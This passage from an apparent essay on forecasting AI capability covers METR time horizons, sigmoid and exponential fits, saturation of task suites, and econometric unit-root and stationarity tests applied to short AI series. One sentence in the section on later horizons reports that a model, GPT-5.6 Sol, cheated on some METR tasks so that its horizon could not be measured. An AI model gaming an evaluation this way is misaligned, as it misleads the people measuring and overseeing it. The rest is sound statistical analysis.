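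### Ceilings on benchmarks and ceilings on capability

A score that flattens near 100% does not show that capability is leveling off. METR's success curve makes this easy to check. In terms of the logit, it is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

If every task in a benchmark has the same length *t* and the time horizon *h* grows exponentially, the logit of the score rises in a straight line over time. The table uses one-hour tasks, the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, and a horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every 196 days.

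| Year | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 3.6 hours | 75% |
| 2 | 13 hours | 90% |
| 3 | 48 hours | 97% |

The yearly gain in the score shrinks from 25 points to 6 as the score nears its ceiling, even though the horizon keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. If capability stopped growing after the first year, the score would stay at 75%. A long stall well below the ceiling is therefore better evidence of a limit on capability than shrinking gains near it, provided the remaining questions have correct answers.

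Nguyen and Fithian plot METR's data this way, with the success rate at seven fixed task lengths on a logit scale against release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide because those tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian note that exponential growth is harder to see in this plot and that the logit scale is not very intuitive.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

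A time horizon has no built-in maximum, so fitting a sigmoid to horizons means claiming that capability itself has a ceiling. Ge and colleagues made this claim in February 2026, then took it to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The argument is milder than the title, as its stated goal is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the February version calls continued exponential growth plausible.

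Their simplest curve has three parameters:

$$H = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *d* is a model's release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The curve gains minutes fastest at its *inflection point* and flattens afterward. METR's researchers had said that a sigmoid fit puts this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already occurred, on 6 June 2025.

That date lets us estimate the ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Those models came out in April and July 2025, so the horizon on 6 June was about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the ceiling is twice that, about three and a half hours.

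The fit also implies a falling growth rate. A logistic curve's growth rate is proportional to the distance left to its ceiling, so by the inflection point it has fallen to half its original value. METR's doubling times had been getting shorter, which means the growth rate was rising.

#### The base-and-reasoning model

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a slowdown. They treat a model's capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is *reasoning*, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

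$$H = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The functions *b* and *r* are sigmoids of the release date, and the reasoning term drops out for models that do not reason. On this account, base models were already leveling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing. The estimated inflection dates are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The total then levels off too, unless another breakthrough of similar size occurs.

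The paper proves that a simplified version of the model, a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component flattens, and finally stops. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and a sigmoid's growth rate always falls, so the curve of the simplified version can never get steeper on a log plot. The fitted model's curve can, because reasoning enters as 1 + *γ*₂*r* and adds almost nothing until *γ*₂*r* becomes large.

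The formula's only variable is release date, with no term for compute, research effort or the chance of a new breakthrough. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether a breakthrough is coming.

#### The error measure

The errors of 27 for the simple sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential come from a longer comparison, which scores five curves in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
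|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

These errors are weak evidence about the shape of the trend, as the bottom row shows. With *γ*₂ set to zero, the two-exponential model becomes a single exponential, the same kind of curve as METR's. The two-exponential model should therefore fit at least as well, yet its error is more than eight times as large as the single exponential's. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted the three base-and-reasoning models to the passes and fails on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The comparison favors the simple sigmoid because it was the only curve fitted to minimize the error that the table reports.

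Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they also scored every curve on the data used to fit it. Their result still shows that a reasonable-looking choice of error scale can move the estimated inflection point from the distant future to the recent past.

### Horizons after the forecast

There was already evidence against the simple sigmoid when the paper came out. The paper's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. A month later, and seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page with a horizon of nearly five hours, well above the sigmoid's implied ceiling. The lower end of its 95% interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, so the result could still have been due to noise.

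METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and, after correcting its fitting code on 3 March, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above three and a half hours. The comparison with the ceiling is inexact because METR had moved to a new task suite. METR said the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-5's had risen by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% as well puts it at 5.3 hours, which is the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half the central estimate.

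Later models are stronger evidence against the sigmoid's ceiling. METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these numbers robust, but even the lowest is three times the sigmoid's ceiling. In November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

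The base-and-reasoning model stayed plausible for longer, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Starting from 110 minutes for o3 and doubling every 207 days, that exponential reaches about eight hours by then. Both components are past their halfway points by that date, so the formula allows less than a fourfold further rise. Its ceiling is therefore below about 32 hours, which is less than a 40-hour working week. This is a weaker test than the one for the simple sigmoid, because the human times in METR's newest suite are mostly estimates.

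These measurements contradict the dates and heights of the two forecast plateaus. They don't rule out a ceiling on capability, and they come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

### Predicting when an S-curve bends

METR had declined from the start to fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks like an exponential. On its results page, METR adds that small differences in such early data can produce wildly different ceilings. Far below its ceiling *γ*, a logistic curve with growth rate *k* and inflection date *t*₀ is approximately

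$$H \approx \gamma\, e^{-k t_0}\, e^{k t}$$

The early data determine the growth rate *k* and the product *γe*<sup>−*kt*₀</sup>, but not the ceiling *γ* and the inflection time *t*₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve.

The curves below show how much the ceiling matters for the invented series. They all start at 14 minutes and initially grow at 2.3 doublings a year, like the fitted log line, and differ only in their ceilings.

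| Ceiling | Horizon at year 2 (last data point) | Inflection | Horizon at year 4 | Horizon at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 267 minutes | year 2.8 | 17 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 hours | 322 minutes | year 3.8 | 58 hours | 97 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 339 minutes | year 6.7 | 135 hours | 2,500 hours |
| None | 339 minutes | never | 137 hours | 3,300 hours |

At the last data point, all four curves are within about 25% of each other. METR's error bars are usually far wider than that, so measurements like METR's could not distinguish a curve that bends within a year from one that never bends. A Bayesian comparison of METR's trend with several alternatives, including a saturating curve, had the same difficulty.

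Forecasters therefore need another way to estimate when a curve will bend. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this gives no indication of when. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same with solar power, but both trends continued. Alexander ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues above both cases as an example of predicting the bend too early.

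The best way to date a bend, on this view, is to understand what drives the trend. A smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an epidemiologist can estimate how many people a disease will infect. Without such knowledge, Alexander falls back on *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *x* years is

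$$P = \frac{x}{a + x}$$

Counted from 2019, *a* was seven years, so the median forecast is another seven years and the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the process began. If the process is reasoning, which was about 20 months old at the time, the chance that it ends within two years is about 55%. Choosing a start date means deciding whether AI progress is one process or a series of technologies that each run out, which is the point that Ge and colleagues dispute. Lindy's law also counts a speed-up, like a slowdown, as the end of a trend. Alexander concedes that it is unclear what the underlying probability distribution means for AI. The rule works best as a check on anyone who expects a bend this year without a specific reason.

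### Estimates near the top of the task suite

A task suite has a ceiling even if capability does not. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described the suite it had released the month before as nearly saturated. According to Metavert, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30.

METR's tasks include many that a model in the middle of the range usually passes and many that it usually fails, so the point where its success rate crosses 50% is easy to locate. A model near the top passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies where there are few of them, and the estimate depends on how steeply the assumed curve falls.

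Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, and the data provide little information about longer tasks. The logit of 0.7 is 0.85. If the logit falls by 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the success rate reaches 50% after 1.4 doublings, at 10.6 hours. If it falls by 0.9, the success rate reaches 50% after 0.94 doublings, at 7.7 hours, although the model performs the same on four-hour tasks in both cases.

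Much of the information about the slope comes from very short tasks that don't test the model's limits. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the model fails, the penalty is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure at even odds. AI models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the resulting penalties flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

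In its March 2026 note, METR measured the effect by artificially recording every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon changed much, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the suite's upper limit.

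The note then tried about ten other success curves on Opus 4.6. One was a logit curve capped at a 99.5% success rate. Another used the fat-tailed Cauchy distribution, and several made almost no assumption about shape. The reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Across recent models, they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and improved on the shared-slope curve by letting difficulty vary flexibly with task length. The predictions improved mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the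 strongest models, their curves were nearly the same as the shared-slope logistic.

Part of the disagreement between curves comes from errors in the task lengths. METR estimated the horizons without those errors by adding extra noise to the lengths and extrapolating backward from how the horizons changed. The adjusted 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged only from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across four success curves. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowered the range to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The sigmoid's ceiling would be at about that level after the 55% adjustment, so the case against that forecast is stronger with the later models than with Opus 4.6 alone.

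Some corrections raise the horizon. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them increases horizons by 28% to 47%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Adding longer tasks moves the 50% point back into the middle of the suite, but long tasks are expensive to time. METR found in its note that 80% of researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the length implied by actual attempts. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 relies mostly on such estimates, so its horizons depend less on the assumed success curve and more on how accurately people estimate the length of untimed tasks.

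## Stationarity and unit roots

A forecaster who starts from the latest AI model assumes that its distance from the fitted line will last, while one who follows the line assumes that the distance will fade. For more than forty years, econometricians have debated which assumption is right, mainly for national income. The answer affects how wide a forecast interval should be and which regressions a forecaster can trust.

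### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

A series is *stationary* if its mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between values a fixed number of steps apart) do not change over time. No growing series is stationary, but a simple operation makes some of them so. If subtracting a fixed line is enough, the series is *trend-stationary*:

$$L_t = a + g\,t + u_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the log level at step *t*, *g* is the growth per step and $u_t$ is a stationary deviation from the line. If the series becomes stationary only after differencing, it has a *unit root*, or is difference-stationary. The simplest example is a random walk with drift, in which the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent shocks that average zero:

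$$L_t = L_{t-1} + g + \varepsilon_t$$

Substituting the equation into itself until it reaches the starting value gives

$$L_t = L_0 + g\,t + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

Both kinds of series grow by *g* per step on average. The trend-stationary equation includes only the current deviation from the trend, while the random walk includes the sum of every shock so far, so each shock permanently changes its level.

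Many series lie between these cases. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the trend line, and suppose that a fraction φ of it survives each step:

$$d_t = \varphi\,d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

After *k* steps, a share $\varphi^k$ of a shock remains. After four steps, the share is 6% if φ is 0.5, 66% if φ is 0.9 and 100% if φ is 1. The term "unit root" comes from the equation 1 − φ*z* = 0, whose solution, or root, is 1 when φ is 1. If φ is greater than 1, the root is *explosive*, and each departure from the line grows.

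AI capability data probably contain both extremes, since measurement errors fade at once and real gains can last.

### Intervals around a line and around a random walk

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the variance of a forecast *h* steps ahead from *T* observations. For a trend-stationary series with deviations of standard deviation σ, it is approximately

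$$V_{\text{trend}} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{T} + \frac{12h}{T^2} + \frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right)$$

The 1 is the single deviation at the date of the forecast. The other terms reflect uncertainty about where the line is and how steep it is. For a random walk whose shocks have standard deviation σ, it is

$$V_{\text{walk}} = \sigma^2 h\left(1 + \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

Here *h* shocks accumulate before the forecast date, and the *h*/*T* term reflects uncertainty about the drift.

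Suppose there are 20 observations, σ is 0.5 doublings and the forecast is eight steps ahead. The trend variance is 0.25 × 1.536 = 0.384, so the standard deviation is 0.62 doublings. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 1.21 doublings, either way, which is a factor of 2.3. The random-walk variance is 0.25 × 8 × 1.4 = 2.8, so the interval extends 3.28 doublings either way, a factor of about 10. Around a median forecast of 100 hours, the interval is 43 to 232 hours under the trend model and 10 to 971 hours under the random walk.

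Dividing these uncertainties by the growth rate converts them from doublings to time. At METR's long-run pace of about 1.9 doublings a year, the date of reaching a given time horizon is uncertain by about eight months either way if the trend is fixed, and by about 21 months either way if it follows a random walk.

These intervals assume that the forecaster has chosen the right model. Clements and Hendry also derive the forecast errors that result from choosing the wrong one. The table applies their formulas to the same example and gives each interval as a factor either way.

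| How the series behaves | Model the forecaster uses | Interval the forecaster reports | Interval needed to cover 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Fixed trend | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Fixed trend | Random walk | 25 | 3.3 |
| Random walk | Random walk | 10 | 10 |
| Random walk | Fixed trend | 2.8 | 15 |

Modelling a trend-stationary series as a random walk makes the forecast only slightly worse but the reported interval far too wide. Fitting a fixed trend to a random walk is more dangerous. Because the line runs close to the past data, the forecaster reports an interval of a factor of 2.8, which would contain the outcome only about half the time.

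Even a long record can leave the choice between a fixed trend and a random walk ambiguous. Clements and Hendry fitted both models to British national income from 1870 to 1993. The fixed-trend intervals were generally too narrow and the random-walk intervals too wide. The random walk forecast better at short range, and the trend did better 75 and 100 years ahead, though those comparisons rest on few observations. They add that a model with a unit root forecasts better after a *structural break*, a date at which the level or slope of the trend changes, because each new forecast starts from the latest value.

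The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which widens the interval again. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the falling costs of technologies as random walks with drift and use Student's *t* distribution to account for the uncertainty in σ. With 20 past changes, the factor of 10 becomes about 11, and with five it becomes about 80.

The growth rate may also follow a random walk. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* points out that US output grew much faster in the 1960s than in the 1950s. If the growth rate follows a random walk, the series needs differencing twice, and the best forecast continues the latest growth rate rather than the average. Forecast uncertainty also grows much faster with the horizon. Eight steps ahead, growth-rate shocks of 0.1 doublings per step add about as much variance as level shocks of 0.5 doublings.

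### The Dickey–Fuller test

The standard test for a unit root comes from work that David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979. The tester estimates the regression

$$\Delta L_t = \alpha + \beta t + \rho L_{t-1} + c_1 \Delta L_{t-1} + \dots + c_p \Delta L_{t-p} + e_t$$

where $\Delta L_t$ is the change in the log level and ρ equals φ − 1. The lagged changes absorb short-run correlation, and a test that includes them is an *augmented* Dickey–Fuller test. If the series returns to a trend line, a high value tends to precede a smaller gain, so ρ is negative. If the series has a unit root, its current height gives no information about the next change, and ρ is zero.

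The null hypothesis is a unit root, and the tester keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong. The tester divides the estimate of ρ by its standard error and rejects the unit root if the ratio is negative enough. The usual *t* tables do not apply, because the estimate of ρ tends to be negative even when the true value is zero. With 25 observations and a trend in the regression, the 5% threshold is −3.60, compared with about −1.7 in the usual tables.

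This test cannot be computed on the invented series. The four half-yearly gains are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 doublings, so the equation $\Delta L_t = 0.9 + 0.1t$ fits them perfectly with ρ equal to zero. The standard error is also zero, so the ratio of the two is undefined. Even without a perfect fit, estimating three coefficients from four changes would leave one degree of freedom.

#### The KPSS test

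Denis Kwiatkowski, Peter Phillips, Peter Schmidt and Yongcheol Shin published a test in 1992 that reverses the hypotheses. The null is that the series is stationary around a line, and the alternative is a unit root. The tester fits the line, takes the residuals and adds them up from the start to get running totals $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_T$. The statistic is

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{S_1^2 + S_2^2 + \dots + S_T^2}{T^2\,\hat\lambda^2}$$

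where $\hat\lambda^2$ is the *long-run variance*, the variance of the residuals adjusted for correlation between nearby ones. If the residuals bounce from one side of the line to the other, the running totals stay small. If they stay on one side for a long time, as those of a random walk do, the totals grow, and a large statistic counts against stationarity.

For the invented series, the residuals from the log line are 0.1, −0.05, −0.1, −0.05 and 0.1. The running totals are 0.1, 0.05, −0.05, −0.1 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.025. With a variance of 0.007, the statistic is 0.025/(25 × 0.007) = 0.143, just under the 5% threshold of 0.146. That threshold is a large-sample value and means little for five points. The result also depends on how the tester adjusts the variance, since allowing for correlation between residuals up to two steps apart raises the statistic to 0.214, above the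 threshold.

If the Dickey–Fuller test rejects its null hypothesis and the KPSS test does not, the series looks trend-stationary. If only KPSS rejects, the series looks like it has a unit root. If neither rejects, the data are not informative enough to tell which. If both reject, something else is wrong, often a break in the trend.

#### Right-tailed tests

A Dickey–Fuller ratio too high to be consistent with a unit root suggests an explosive root. Economists use this right-tailed test to look for bubbles in asset prices, often repeating the regression over many windows of the data and keeping the largest ratio.

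The result of a test for an explosive root depends heavily on the scale. A time horizon in minutes that doubles every six months has φ = 2 per six-month step, so the test would show an explosive root for any steady exponential growth. Testing for superexponential growth requires the log level, where an explosive root means the time horizon is growing as a double exponential.

The test result also depends on whether the trend term β*t* is included. In the invented series, leaving it out gives a double exponential, with φ = 1.09 and a ratio of about 35, where anything much above zero is evidence of an explosive root. Including it gives a quadratic, with φ = 1 exactly and steady acceleration. The test cannot show which is right. If the last horizon was really 243 minutes instead of 364, the estimate of φ without the trend term falls to 0.93 and the evidence of explosive growth disappears.

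#### How much data the tests need

The *power* of a test is its chance of rejecting the null when the null is false. In 1996 Graham Elliott, Thomas Rothenberg and James Stock calculated the greatest power that any test of a unit root could have in large samples, at the 5% level. For a series with a linear trend, the best possible test has a 50% chance of detecting that shocks fade when

$$T(1 - \varphi) \approx 13.5$$

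An efficient test at the 5% level has an even chance of rejecting a unit root when the number of observations, multiplied by the fraction of a shock that fades each step, is about 13.5 for a series with a trend or about 7 for one without. If shocks lose a tenth of their size each step, a trending series therefore needs about 135 observations. The ordinary Dickey–Fuller test needs more.

Measuring more often does not help a unit-root test much, because a shock has less time to fade between closely spaced observations and φ moves nearer to 1. The test's power depends mainly on how long the record is compared with how long shocks last. If half of every shock faded within a year, the best test would need roughly 20 years of data for a 50% chance of detecting the fading.

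Some researchers have tried to improve the tests with machine learning. *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021) combines several machine-learning methods into one test and reports markedly better accuracy. It identifies series with φ close to 1 as the cases that show how good a test is.

### Regressions between trending series

Unit roots can also mislead a forecaster who relates one series to another. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks and regressed one on the other. The standard test found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. They called this *spurious regression*. It happens because each random walk wanders far from its starting point and stays away, so two of them often appear to move together. Adding data makes the relationship look even more significant.

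A regression on time can go wrong in the same way. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, analyze how the usual estimates and tests behave when someone fits a time trend to a series that has none. Clements and Hendry measured the effect by simulation, using 100 observations, growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%. The standard formula understated the uncertainty of the fitted slope by a factor of 12 when the series was a random walk. It overstated the uncertainty by a factor of 10 when the series was trend-stationary and the forecaster averaged its growth rates instead of fitting a trend.

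Permanent shocks only modestly increase the uncertainty about the doubling time in METR's original trend. If the 12 frontier models followed a random walk with permanent shocks of half a doubling, the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3 would have a 95% interval of about 3.3 doublings either way. The doubling time would then be between 151 and 267 days, compared with the 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues reported. Permanent shocks matter much more for the forecast, because new shocks keep adding to its uncertainty.

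Two series with unit roots can have a real relationship. They are *cointegrated* if some linear combination of them is stationary, as when two prices each wander but never drift far apart. A common test, which Granger developed with Robert Engle, is to regress one series on the other and then run a Dickey–Fuller test on the residuals. The thresholds are stricter than usual because the regression has already made the residuals as small as possible. If the residuals have no unit root, the relationship is more than a coincidence of trends.

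In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows in proportion to computing power. This implies cointegration, so the log of the horizon minus a constant multiple of the log of compute should be stationary around a constant. They sensibly used model families of different sizes as evidence instead of a cointegration test, which would have almost no power on a dozen points.

Differencing every series would avoid spurious regressions, but it does harm when a series is trend-stationary. The change in such a series is $g + u_t - u_{t-1}$, so successive changes tend to move in opposite directions, as they do with measurement errors in growth rates. Their correlation is −0.5 if the deviations are independent. *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias* notes that the usual models of changes rule out this exact pattern, so fitting one to an over-differenced series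 misspecifies it. Differencing also discards how far the series is from its trend line, which a forecaster needs to know to predict a return to the line. In the earlier example, losing this information roughly doubles the mean squared error of the forecast.

### Breaks that look like unit roots

Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, applied Dickey–Fuller tests to 14 long American series, including output, wages and prices. They could not reject a unit root in any except unemployment. If output does have a unit root, a recession lowers it permanently, and the common practice of studying business cycles as deviations from a smooth trend is mistaken.

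Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, objected that standard unit root tests assume a trend without breaks. If a series is stationary around a line that drops or bends once, a single straight line fitted to the whole period is too low for years and then too high for years, so the residuals look like those of a random walk. Perron proved that the tests then fail to reject the unit root even with unlimited data.

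Perron's tests allow for one break, in 1929 for the Nelson and Plosser data and in 1973 for postwar output. They reject a unit root in 11 of the 14 Nelson and Plosser series and in postwar output. On this account, the Great Crash and the oil shock were the only shocks that had lasting effects on the American economy.

But Perron had chosen the break dates after looking at history. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, let the data choose the date and raised the thresholds for rejecting a unit root, because searching for the most favorable break makes rejection more likely. They found less evidence against unit roots than Perron had. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, recalculated the original tests with distributions suited to short samples. For many of the series, the tests could not distinguish between the two rival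 descriptions, even though these were very different economically.

Any series can look trend-stationary if the analyst allows a trend break at every surprise, but tests that allow no breaks tend to find unit roots. This choice matters for AI data if, as several analysts think, the pace of progress changed around 2024. Ignoring a single such change could make steady progress around a kinked line look like a random walk.

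### Hours worked: opposite answers from levels and differences

Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, found that hours worked fell persistently after an unexpected improvement in technology, whereas the simplest models of the business cycle imply that people work more. Most of the results held in the majority of the G7 countries.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, assumed that only technology affects productivity in the long run, as Galí had. Using American data for 1948 to 2001, they found that a technology shock initially cut hours by 0.31% when they used the growth rate of hours per person, but raised them by 0.34% when they used the level.

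Unit-root tests could not settle which version was right. The Dickey–Fuller ratio was −2.46, short of the −2.57 needed to reject a unit root at the 10% level. The KPSS statistic was 1.24, well above the standard 5% threshold of 0.46, which seems to reject stationarity. But the KPSS test rejects too often when a series is stationary and slow to return to its mean. Christiano and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 data sets from their stationary model, and 5% of those had a KPSS statistic above 2.06. Using 2.06 as the threshold, they could not reject stationarity either.

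Their 216 quarters of data were too few to test reliably for a unit root in a series this persistent. The largest root in their stationary model was 0.972, so half of a shock could remain after six years. With *T* = 216 and φ = 0.972, *T*(1 − φ) is about 6. Even the best test of a series without a trend needs a value of 7 to have an even chance of rejecting a unit root.

Christiano and colleagues compared the models by how well each could explain the other's results. When they simulated data from the level model, in which hours rise, and analyzed the data in differences, hours appeared to fall on average by nearly as much as in the real data. Over-differencing could therefore account for the fall reported in the literature. When they simulated data from the difference model and analyzed it in levels, hours fell on average, so that model could produce the observed rise only through sampling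 noise. These results put the odds at about two to one for the level model, and a further check on the strength of their statistical instruments made the odds overwhelming.

In *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements*, Fernald (2007) found a problem that neither version had addressed. American productivity grew quickly until about 1973, slowly until about 1997 and quickly again after that. Hours per person were also high, then low, then high. Fernald replaced the productivity data with a series that was 1 in the fast periods and 0 in the slow one, and the level model still showed hours rising significantly. The estimated response came from this shared pattern, which Fernald says may be a chance correlation of three data points.

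After Fernald removed each period's average growth from productivity, hours fell in the level model as well. The comparison method of Christiano and colleagues favored models with these breaks in average growth over models without them. So a careful test had favored one of two specifications that both omitted the breaks, which mattered more than the choice between levels and differences.

### Short, noisy series of AI records

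No one appears to have published a unit-root or stationarity test on an AI capability series, including METR's time horizons and the ECI. METR's trend line and the sigmoids of Ge and colleagues are fixed curves, so a forecast from either assumes that departures from the curve are temporary. The data are poorly suited to a formal test.

METR's data contain too few record-setting models for a unit-root test to be informative. Ge and colleagues count 15, while the standard Dickey–Fuller table begins at 25 observations. Even the best test has only an even chance of detecting that shocks fade when *T*(1 − φ) ≈ 13.5. With *T* = 15, this gives φ = 0.1, which means nine-tenths of each shock would have to disappear before the next record. This is a rough guide because the formula is a large-sample approximation, but failing to reject a unit root in such a series would be almost no evidence that it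 has one.

Measurement error pushes the results the other way. An error in one model's horizon does not carry over to the next model's, so it looks like a shock that fades immediately. Suppose the true log horizons of 20 models follow a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, as METR's typical error bars imply. After a forecaster removes a fitted line, the true deviations have an average variance of about 0.08 and the errors have a variance of 0.25. Error therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variance around the line. A simple Dickey–Fuller regression would estimate φ at about 0.25, even though the true shocks are permanent.

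Adding lagged changes to the regression corrects for this in a long series, but each lag uses up an observation and adds a coefficient to estimate. The KPSS test does not solve the problem, because the errors inflate the variance in its denominator and make it less likely to detect the random walk. Both tests then favor the fixed trend, which gives the narrower forecast interval.

Measurement error also affects which model forecasts better. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks in which each shock partly reversed at the next step, as measurement error would cause. In their most extreme case, equivalent to measurement errors about nine times as large as the permanent shocks, a fixed-trend model gave better forecasts than a random-walk model in samples of fewer than 100 observations, although it was the wrong model.

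Model releases are also unevenly spaced, while the standard tests assume equal steps. A random walk driven by steady research should accumulate more variance over a seven-month gap than over a one-month gap, but the size of the gap matters less if shocks come from individual models. Interpolating METR's record from 2019 to 2026 would produce nearly 90 monthly values, but it would add no information and would create artificial correlations between neighboring months.

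Finally, a series of records can never fall. If successive models gain 0.4 doublings on average and the error in each difference is 0.7 doublings, a better model would fail to set a record about 29% of the time. Excluding these models leaves only positive changes, which no longer have the distribution that the tables assume. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the highest benchmark score so far at every date, not only the dates when a record was set. But a lucky score then stays in the series until another model beats it, which gives a temporary error some of the persistence of a permanent shock.

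#### Pooling many short series

Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem, because most of their series were much too short for unit-root tests, often only 15 or 20 years long. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that showed significant improvement. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the five latest changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs.

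This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the typical size of that technology's shocks so they could test all the technologies together. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the random-walk formula predicts, after allowing for some positive correlation between successive changes. The random walk also forecast better than several alternatives. In economics, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six methods on ten variables from many countries and also finds random-walk intervals reasonably accurate at 10 and 25 years for variables that plausibly have unit roots.

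Pooling AI benchmarks would work less well. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied are fairly separate, but the same few AI models set the records on most benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks would give far fewer than twenty independent histories, and many of the scores would be close to their ceilings.

METR's data limit how large the permanent shocks could have been. The regression on the 15 record-setting models has an R² of 0.98, with a scatter of about half a doubling around the line. If all of that scatter is measurement error, a two-year forecast of the true horizon has a 95% interval of about a factor of 1.7 either way. If it all comes from permanent shocks, those shocks are about 0.75 doublings a year, and the interval is about a factor of 5 either way.

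The cost data suggest a still wider interval. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with shock size rising by about 0.76 for each unit of annual improvement in natural logs. DNA sequencing, the fastest, improved by 0.84 a year with shocks of 0.83. METR's time horizon has grown by about 1.3 natural log units a year. If the same relationship held, its shocks would be about 1.4 doublings a year and its two-year interval would span more than a factor of 20. This extrapolates beyond the fastest technology in the data, and task lengths may not behave like unit costs. METR's horizons have been steadier than this so far, though the record is under eight years long.

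## Whether capability has a natural unit

The forecasting methods covered so far take the plotted quantity as given and differ in how they extrapolate it. But the same series of AI models can show steady progress on one axis and accelerating progress on another, and researchers disagree about which axis, if any, measures capability. METR plots minutes of human work, while Epoch AI plots ECI points. A bend in either plot is evidence about AI only if the scale is a suitable measure of capability.

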